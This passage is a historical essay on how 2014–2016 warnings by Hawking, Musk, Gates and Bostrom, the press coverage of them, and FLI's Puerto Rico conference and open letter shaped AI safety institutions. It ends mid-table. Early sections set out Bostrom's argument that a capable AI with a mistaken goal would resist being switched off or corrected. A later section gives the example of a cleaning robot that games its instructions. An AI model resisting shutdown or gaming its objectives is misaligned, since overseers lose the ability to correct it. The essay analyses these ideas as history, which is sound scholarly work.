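# How high-profile warnings between 2014 and 2016 shaped AI safety funding and institutions

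## Who warned about AI, what they said, and what existed before

Between 2014 and 2016 several famous people, most of them from outside artificial intelligence (AI) research, warned publicly that machines far more capable than humans could end human civilisation or permanently damage it. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates drew most of the attention. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the fullest version of the argument, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, was the most prominent AI researcher to join them. By the end of 2016 there was a grant programme devoted to the problem, along with new university centres and OpenAI, a company with rich backers that was sympathetic to the concern. The warnings may explain these developments, but so may the work a small group of people had already been doing on the problem for more than a decade,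 and the rapid improvement of AI itself in the same months.

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "AI safety" is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems, including ones much more capable than today's, from causing serious harm.

### The argument behind the warnings

The oldest piece of the argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that beat people at every such task would also design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought all would be well if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under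 control", a condition quoted in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015).

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom bases his argument that a superintelligent AI might not be docile on two claims, which Brundage summarizes in a review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence in this sense only measures how well an agent achieves its goals. A mind as able as Einstein's could in principle want above all to count blades of grass. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals, getting smarter and acquiring resources.

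Suppose the builders of a very capable machine give it a goal slightly different from the one they meant, then notice the mistake and try to switch the machine off or rewrite the goal. Either change would make the machine do less for its current goal, so even without malice it has a reason to stop them. If it is much more capable than they are, it may succeed. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a machine told to keep people "safe and happy", which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

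To explain how fast such a machine could arrive, Bostrom treats the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of this work itself, each gain in ability adds to the effort, so growth can keep accelerating unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Brundage reports two doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a large collection of separate skills with no single place to improve it, so one project would be unlikely to get far ahead of the whole world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that extra funding reliably speeds up a technology. Both objections concern speed and don't address the two claims about goals, but slower growth would give people many more chances to catch a bad goal while they could still fix it.

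The people making the argument also did not generally claim that dangerous AI was close. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, tried to correct that impression in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted research to begin because they thought the safety problem would also take decades. The scientists themselves did not expect human-level AI to be especially remote. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives the median answers from a 2012–13 survey as a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Muehlhauser cites a survey of the most-cited AI scientists in which the average probability of an "existential catastrophe" was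 "just 8%", which is not reassuring for an outcome that includes human extinction.

### The field at the start of 2014

In early 2014, people could work on AI safety full time at about four organizations, one of which was just starting, and the whole field probably spent at most a few million dollars a year.

MIRI was the oldest of these groups. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and only later turned to reducing the risk that someone else would build an unfriendly one. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with money from the futurist James Martin. FHI covered every kind of existential risk, from engineered diseases to exotic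 physics. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which the astrophysicist Martin Rees co-founded, launched in 2013. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed in 2014. According to the EA Forum, its founders were Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Tallinn was already one of the main funders of the earlier groups.

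FHI shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good. They were naturally drawn to Bostrom's argument that if the future could hold trillions of lives, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than almost any ordinary charity.

The field also had a reputation problem. Many of its founders came out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind, and much of the early discussion took place on transhumanist mailing lists. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told Khatchadourian. He thought academics stayed away for fear of being associated with them.

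AI researchers had examined the question once and then mostly dropped it. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. One group covered long-term fears, another covered nearer problems such as privacy and criminal use, and a third covered law and ethics. Panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a symbolic site because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of their own work.

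*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term fears suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Still, the members wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it properly. David McAllester, who led that group, was less comfortable than most, and told Khatchadourian that claiming 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years "feels like hubris to me".

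The panel's one lasting product was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project at Stanford University that Horvitz (2014) traces back to the 2009 discussions in a paper of the same name. So at least one institution of the period had roots among AI researchers five years before Hawking's or Musk's comments on AI made news.

### The warnings, from April 2014 to January 2015

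Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek gave the first of these warnings, in an article prompted by the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*. A version was on the Huffington Post by 22 April 2014, and The Independent printed it on 1 May. The Independent's headline named only Hawking, and by October a writer for the Daily Dot was calling the article "his essay".

The article begins with recent progress in AI and the benefits that more of it could bring. It then turns to the risks, starting with autonomous weapons, followed by economic upheaval and machines that could outwit human leaders. It says that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", and perhaps the last if people fail to learn how to avoid the dangers. The effects depend on who controls AI in the short term, and on "whether it can be controlled at all" in the long term. The article says that hardly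 anyone was doing serious research on these questions outside CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI, and urges people to think about what could be done now. It does not propose halting or regulating AI research.

Russell, co-author of the field's leading textbook, was the only one of the four who worked in AI. Three of the four were recommending organisations they belonged to. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. Tegmark had also co-founded FLI, and the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* describes Hawking as a founding member of its scientific advisory board. They may well have been right about the shortage of research, but the article was less independent than it must have seemed to newspaper readers.

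Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States in September; BillK (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave both dates to a transhumanist mailing list. Bostrom, a philosopher who did not build AI systems, had written about the subject since the 1990s. He argued that catastrophe was the likely default result of creating a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. He thought human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century but might come much sooner or much later. He also wrote, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." The International Business Times' *Elon Musk* described the book as one that "involves a robot uprising", which nearly reverses Bostrom's argument that the machine would do damage by carrying out its instructions.

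Musk's first contribution was a tweet on 3 August 2014 that called *Superintelligence* worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both tweets. Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was not an AI researcher, but he had some inside view of the industry because he had invested in Vicarious, a start-up that aimed at human-level vision, language and motor control.

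His better-known remark came on 24 October, at a symposium on aerospace engineering at MIT, after an audience member asked whether he planned to enter AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk said that if he "had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI. He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", "maybe" national and international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." Some coverage dropped his hedges. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported him as saying without qualification that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) turned "some regulatory oversight" into a strong suggestion of "strict regulations", directly above a transcript that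 does not contain those words.

Hawking's second warning, which the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014, is the one most people remember. It came in reply to a question about his speech equipment, a new system from Intel with software that learned to predict his next word. According to the fuller quotation in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he said that the "primitive forms" of AI already in existence had proved very useful, but that he thought the development of full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes this widely repeated warning without the words "I think". He gave the same reason as Good, that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever faster rate and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In the published quotations he mentioned neither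 mistaken goals nor research that might help, so the public heard a much starker prediction than the article he had signed in the spring.

Gates spoke last and said the least, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015. A user asked how much of an existential threat he thought machine superintelligence would be, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints his reply: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough "to be a concern" a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. His answer did not mention extinction, although the question had. The Week's *Bill Gates* ran it under the headline that AI "is a threat to humans", and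 pointed out that Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, the company Gates co-founded, had played down the danger a few days before. Gates knew software as well as anyone in business but had no record in AI research. He repeated his concern on Reddit in March 2016 (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*).

Gates first commented on 28 January, after FLI had held its conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on AI research. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) mentions that Musk had also given $10 million for research by then. Gates cannot have caused any of these events, though he may have helped to keep the subject respectable afterwards.

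### What was happening in AI at the same time

| Date | Warnings and organisations | Events in AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | | Google buys DeepMind |
| April–May 2014 | Article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | |
| August and October 2014 | Musk's tweets; his remarks at MIT | |
| November 2014 | | Google shows a system that writes captions for photographs |
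| December 2014 | Hawking's BBC interview | |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference; open letter; Musk's $10 million; Gates's comment | |
| December 2015 | Founding of OpenAI | |
| March 2016 | Gates repeats his concern | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go |
| During 2016 | Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, adopts AI safety as a focus area | |

The right-hand column is the main rival explanation for what followed. From about 2010 researchers found that deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, worked far better once they had enough data and fast enough processors. Khatchadourian tells a story that gives a feel for the pace. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that a machine able to describe the content of an image would take at least another twenty years of basic research. Google announced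 one a month later. (Poggio was unmoved, and said that the system did not understand what it saw.)

Companies were also investing in AI. DeepMind, a London company, had built a program that learned to play seven Atari video games given only the goal of maximising its score, and it beat human experts at three of them. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, lists DeepMind among nine AI and robotics companies that Google had bought. All this was known before most of the warnings. Near its start, the article by Hawking and his co-authors mentions self-driving cars and an "IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments", so the progress may well have prompted both the warnings and the response to them.

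Bart Selman of Cornell University, Horvitz's co-chair on the 2009 panel, gave the most direct testimony for this view. He wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 AI researchers thought the warnings came from outside the field and were too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of them had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. He did not attribute the change to Hawking or Musk. Russell similarly told Khatchadourian that nearly every colleague he talked to had seen progress they "just didn't expect".

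Both men were well placed to know, but they were explaining why researchers changed their minds, not why donors gave money. Musk's first tweet pointed to Bostrom's book, not to a result in computer vision. AlphaGo's timing alone makes it a weaker alternative explanation. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one more than a year after the Puerto Rico conference and three months after OpenAI was founded, so it can only help explain what happened later in 2016.

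## How the press carried the warnings

Most people learned of the warnings from short news stories, not from hearing Musk speak at MIT or reading Bostrom's book. Many of those stories were by journalists rewriting somebody else's report. The usual story had a famous speaker, a quote short enough for a headline and, very often, a reference to a film that readers already knew. Once one outlet published it, others could repeat it with very little work.

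### One remark and its retellings

Musk's comments of 24 October 2014 are a useful case because full quotations survive alongside the shortened ones. AI was a small part of the event. *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*, on SpacePolicyOnline.com, reports that the head of MIT's aeronautics department interviewed Musk on stage about rockets, Mars, Tesla cars and hyperloops (Musk's idea for very fast passenger transport), among other topics. The site's own report covered only space. The MIT News summary of BetaBoston's story about the talk is about humans becoming a "multi-planet" species and does not mention AI. According to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI*, the question about AI came 67 minutes into the video.

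Musk replied with a hedged guess that AI was the biggest existential threat, a tentative suggestion of oversight, and the line about "summoning the demon." He then mentioned the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control what he summons, and added that HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to the AI he had in mind. Strange (2014) reported the answer for the technology site Mashable in *We are 'summoning the demon' with AI*, and more or less openly chose which part to emphasize. After quoting the guess and the suggestion of oversight, Strange commented, "Sounds reasonable. Prudent even." Strange then introduced the demon with "But then…" and the headline repeated it.

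The wording of Musk's remark changed as the story spread. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, based his TIME article on a Washington Post report, and Fortune republished it. This version said Musk spoke "in no uncertain terms" and called for an international regulatory framework, although he had offered a guess and a "maybe". Digital Trends, which took the story from TechCrunch, said the purpose of oversight was to stop machines "from enslaving humanity", whereas Musk's own reason was to make sure "that we don't do something very foolish". Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a copy of The Independent's article, leaves out oversight altogether. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* compared AI with two threats that Musk's answer didn't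 mention, and identified the interviewer as MIT's president. ITPro's headline, *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'*, changed the demon to a devil. Holley (2018), in *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*, still called it a devil three and a half years later when listing Musk's past warnings for the Washington Post.

Some retellings were careful. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* kept the passage on oversight, as might be expected from a research centre that wanted people to take the risk seriously. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* also quoted the answer at length, though its headline was about Musk being too distracted to hear the next question. Even first-hand coverage could lose the caution in the headline. The Live Science reporter was in the room and included every hedge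 in the article, but the headline had none. Readers who read past the headlines could often learn roughly what Musk had said.

Some of the film imagery also came from Musk himself. He mentioned HAL, and in June 2014 he had told CNBC that there were "movies about this, you know, like Terminator", a remark that Manchester University's *Worries Musk* quotes from The Guardian. Hawking mentioned no film in the published quotations from his BBC interview, but reporters added one. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* compared his scenario to the Terminator films, and Zipkin (2014), writing for Entrepreneur, asked readers if they remembered Skynet, the hostile computer network in those films. The comparison made the danger easy to picture, but it suggested a machine that hates people instead of one that pursues a badly chosen goal.

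Reporters also reused each warning in the next story. When Hawking spoke in December, the BBC added Musk's "our biggest existential threat", again omitting that he had framed it as a guess. It also quoted a dissenter, Cleverbot creator Rollo Carpenter, who believed that people would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014), the short version that the news agency sent to other outlets, omits both Carpenter and the question about speech software that prompted Hawking's answer. By January 2015, it was standard to open an article on AI risk with the Hawking and Musk quotations. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who thought that dangerous AI was probably decades away, began World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* with both and went on to *Robocop*, *Terminator* and *Her*, although he was mostly trying to reassure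 readers.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

A few striking headlines are poor evidence of how the press covered AI overall. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured AI coverage in the New York Times. Horvitz had also convened the 2009 panel on AI's long-term future. They collected every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and extracted the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". This left more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI.

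Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then read each paragraph and rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, both on five-point scales. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or "loss of control", meaning people losing control of powerful AI systems. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

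The share of articles that mentioned AI rose sharply from late 2009, more than four years before the first of the famous warnings, so Hawking and Musk did not create the newspaper's interest in AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the thirty years, and both kinds became more common after 2009. A regular reader in 2015 would probably have met more hope than fear. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the rise unclear, but note that it followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the 2009 Asilomar meeting. One article they quote from that year, evidently about the same meeting, describes computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating limits on research. The panel's own report had expressed overall scepticism about loss of control, so at least one newspaper was making AI scientists sound more frightened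 than they were years before the celebrity warnings.

The share of AI articles that raised loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. This result bears most directly on the warnings, but it is also one of the less secure, because the loss-of-control label appears only 231 times in thirty years.

Part of the difficulty is the rule for counting a label. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if at least one of the three workers ticked it. To measure the resulting error, they checked for themselves every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for one concern, military uses of AI. In the table, "precision" is the share of counted paragraphs that really express the concern, and "recall" is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that the rule counts.

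| Workers who must tick the concern | Precision | Recall (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| At least two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

A stricter rule would have removed the errors but also discarded two fifths of the real cases, too many to lose when there were so few to begin with. Recall in the first row is perfect by construction, because the researchers never looked for paragraphs that all three workers had missed.

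A precision of 0.81 means that about one in five counted paragraphs was mislabelled. If that rate held for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 paragraphs would be wrong. The error rate could easily be higher, because a killer drone is easier to recognise than a worry about control. Such errors would produce an upward trend only if they became more frequent over time, so the direction is probably right. The claim of "more than tripled" is much less certain, because the label appears fewer than eight times a year on average and the 1980s baseline comes from only four years of newspapers.

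Fast and Horvitz then looked for the same trend among ordinary people. They trained a simple program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise talk of losing control of AI, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". A hand check of 100 posts found a precision of 0.8. The concern rose on Reddit much as it had in the newspaper, which makes it less likely that the rise merely reflected the choices of a few New York editors. But the check isn't fully independent, because the program was trained on the same imperfect labels and Reddit users discuss what they read in the news.

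None of this isolates the effect of the 2014 warnings, but the data do show some traces of them. "Doomsday" is among the keywords most associated with AI articles in 2010–2015. Fast and Horvitz attribute the growth of ethical concerns partly to existential worries, and quote a 2015 article that names Musk and Hawking. The warnings most likely changed what some of the coverage was about, while the amount of coverage was growing anyway.

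### Famous people as authorities on AI

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has made the main academic criticism of who got heard. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field whom the public treated as authorities in another. The Independent's article on Musk's MIT remark is a clear example. It gave his warning "particular weight" because of his record as a technology pioneer, and cited PayPal, Tesla and the hyperloop. The same article mentioned Stuart Armstrong, whose job at FHI was to study the dangers of AI, but only for his views on unemployment and surveillance. The Christian Science Monitor was just as open in *Will the machines take over?* about why it ran the story, writing that when a man like Musk worries, "the world listens".

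Galanos also traces such statements into policy papers in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds an "overall absence" of AI experts from the debate. In a later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos narrows this finding to three government documents from October 2016, which drew very little on AI specialists and showed the influence of prestigious commentators. Policy papers from 2018 onwards drew on more specialists.

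The criticism fits the press much better than it fits the people who gave the warnings. Stuart Russell, who was among the world's top experts, wrote the spring 2014 article with three others, but The Independent's headline left him out. Walsh, who signed the open letter of January 2015, pointed out that the other signatories included the president of AAAI, the founders of DeepMind and researchers at Google and Microsoft. Galef (2015), in FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter*, names fifteen outlets that covered the letter, although Hawking and Musk had also signed it, which must have helped attract attention.

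"Absence" also looks too strong for Britain. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that Stephen Muggleton, a professor of AI, testified for AAAI in May 2016. The committee also had written evidence from AAAI and a joint submission from FHI, CSER, FLI and a fourth group. So Parliament heard from AI specialists five months before the October documents, and the safety organisations were making their own case to it without relying on a celebrity. Galanos could fairly reply that a hearing is not the same as influence on the final text. But a famous name in a policy paper is also weak evidence of influence, since officials may cite Hawking to introduce a subject they had already decided to cover.

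The specialists were absent partly by choice. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that people like themselves had too little part in policy, but showed little wish to take one. Several also admitted to making slightly exaggerated promises to win grants, so specialists as well as outsiders inflated expectations.

A harder problem is deciding who counts as an expert. Galanos reserves the word for people who build AI systems. They know best what current systems can do, but the warnings were about machines that did not exist yet, and AI researchers had a poor record of predicting when those would come. Walsh wrote that they had been predicting success in "another 30 or 40 years" for the last 30 or 40 years. Elon Musk's experience running a rocket company was no better a qualification. Bostrom's case is less clear. He had worked on the question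 for well over a decade, but whether that made him an expert depends on whether one thinks the question can be studied before such machines exist.

The thesis also suggests that frightening publicity may have helped to sell AI. Galanos borrows the idea from marketing research by Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), who argued that bad publicity can raise sales of a little-known product by making more people aware of it. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, which was already fairly well known by 2014, after five years of rising coverage and Google's purchase of DeepMind. The effect seems more plausible for superintelligence, which few newspaper readers had come across before.

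### Who the press has quoted since

Later counts suggest that reporters also relied on a few prominent names in other coverage of AI. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 analysis by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues of eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, usually chief executives or other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. About one article in eight mentioned Musk.

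Academics made up around 17% of sources, but even that figure overstates how widely reporters drew on them. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published by the Reuters Institute in 2019, measured how often the news mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the United States, and found that a very small group got most of the mentions.

Industry's share was also high in the New York Times from January to March 2024. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted on AI worked for commercial technology companies, and that only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Reporters tended to call company staff "AI experts", but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". These studies started years after the warnings and used different methods, so they can't show whether sourcing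 got better or worse after 2014. But they make it hard to attribute the attention Musk received to the subject of extinction, because journalists also went to well-known businessmen for stories about phones and running shoes.

Existential risk has not come to dominate the coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the risks that news outlets report in different countries and finds that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most prominent, though the mix varied considerably by country. The earlier style of coverage still returns in bursts. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites TIME's June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a headline from the same wave about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator".

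The biggest change is in who gives the warnings. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, discusses Geoffrey Hinton, who has become one of the best-known people to warn about AI and is an expert in the field, since his work on neural networks underlies modern AI. By August 2026, FLI's newsletter had reported that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down. "Expanding expertise" therefore describes 2014 better than the present, when journalists who go to the AI companies for stories can find people there who will also give the warning.

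## How open letters turned celebrity alarm into researchers' support

At the end of 2014, AI researchers could dismiss the best-known warnings about AI because they came from Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Elon Musk, a businessman, neither of whom worked in the field. In January 2015, many of the field's leaders joined Hawking and Musk in signing an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". FLI organised the letter and the closed conference in Puerto Rico that came just before it. The letter's wording was mild enough to be acceptable both to people who feared superintelligence and to people who found that fear far-fetched. This helped FLI attract prominent signatories, but it also means that their signatures are poor evidence of what each of them believed.

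### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, with support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), CSER and Jaan Tallinn. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names a scientific committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. They included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Invited AI researchers could see that respected colleagues were behind the conference, an assurance that neither Musk nor MIRI could have offered.

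Most of the famous warnings came too late to have prompted the meeting. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), FLI had planned it at least six months ahead, so work had begun by early July 2014. Hawking and his co-authors had already published their spring article by then, but Musk's tweets did not come until August, and Hawking's BBC interview not until December. These later warnings may well have made busy people more willing to come. DeepMind's involvement goes back further. CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), a repost of a Wired article, traces it to 2011, when Tallinn introduced himself to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis after a talk. Tallinn was already trying to win people over to AI safety, and he soon invested in the company.

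*2015* (Conn, 2015), a review of FLI's year, puts attendance at about 80, and nearly that many people are named in the group photograph. Attendees included AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers, Google's general counsel and a large contingent from FHI and MIRI. Musk came, but Hawking and Gates are not in the photograph. Howie Lempel, whose biography appears in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), was studying global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, which later became a large funder of the field.

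The organisers left the most controversial subject, superintelligence, until Sunday afternoon. Saturday morning had one overview talk each on law, economics, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the long-term future, with Russell giving the last. After a long break for discussion on the beach, the afternoon session covered jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed routes to human-level AI. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began at four o'clock that afternoon, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and Yudkowsky among the panellists. Monday morning covered law and ethics, including military systems. So a researcher with no interest in superintelligence still had good reasons to attend, and by the time Musk spoke had spent most of two days with the people who worried about it.

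FLI kept the press out and barred participants from sharing anyone's talk or remarks without permission. This was stricter than the usual Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard if they do not name the speaker. FLI said it wanted to encourage candid discussion, which is easy to believe after the autumn's stories about demons and Skynet. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from hearing how much the participants disagreed, and at first FLI would not release a complete list of attendees.

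A little of that discussion became public, but the accounts were not very consistent. Most of the AI researchers present put the odds of human-level AI above 50%, but Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives the period as "this century", while Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, gives it as "our lifetime". For a sixty-year-old professor, those periods differ by decades. *The future of artificial intelligence*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, said such machines were decades or "possibly even centuries" away.

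### What the letter asked people to accept

The FAQ credits the letter to FLI's founders and Russell, working with other AI researchers. The letter was based on a longer document on research priorities. János Kramár and Richard Mallah, both local FLI organisers, wrote much of the first draft, and participants contributed comments. By the end of the conference, Conn writes, "essentially everyone had signed". FLI published the letter on 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories that day.

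The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is four paragraphs long. About half of it describes progress in AI and its possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty. The closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls", and it does not use the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence". The signatories recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not specify a sum of money, a deadline or who should act.

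To sign the letter, a researcher had to believe that AI was advancing, that its effects on society would grow, and that some useful work on steering those effects could start now. Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible could believe all of this. The letter also presents the research as a continuation of AAAI's own 2009 panel, so researchers could sign without feeling that they were siding with Musk against their profession.

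The long-term fears are in the document attached to the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It opens with economics, such as which jobs machines will take over and when, and moves on to law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. It then covers computer science under four headings, which Russell and colleagues use again for very advanced systems.

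| Problem | For systems of the near future | For very capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving that a self-driving car's software behaves as specified | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity: were those the right requirements? | A robot vacuum cleaner that games its instructions | Teaching a machine human values that nobody can write down in full |
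| Security: can outsiders manipulate it? | Resisting hackers | Also containing a system that may itself attack from inside |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Handing control of a car back to the driver | Designing a system that does not resist being switched off |

The vacuum cleaner example shows how the two columns connect. A safety proof shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements. Even with a correct proof, the system can do harm if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements poorly describe what people wanted. Russell and colleagues imagine a robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. This is a harmless version of Bostrom's badly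 chosen goal, and an engineer with no interest in superintelligence could recognise the problem from ordinary software.

Russell and colleagues base their case for the second column on the modest premise that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future is negligible. The reason they give is that experts have a bad record with such statements. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They compare research on the problem to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even though the house will probably not burn down.

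This argument justifies some spending but doesn't establish how much. Rutherford is also a hand-picked example, since plenty of experts have called things impossible and been right. Insurance pays out reliably, but research done decades early may turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine. Still, it was a clever argument for a divided profession, because a researcher who put the chance at 2% could accept it as easily as one who put it at 90%.

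### Who signed, and what their signatures show

FLI's list of prominent signatories covers almost every faction in the debate.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
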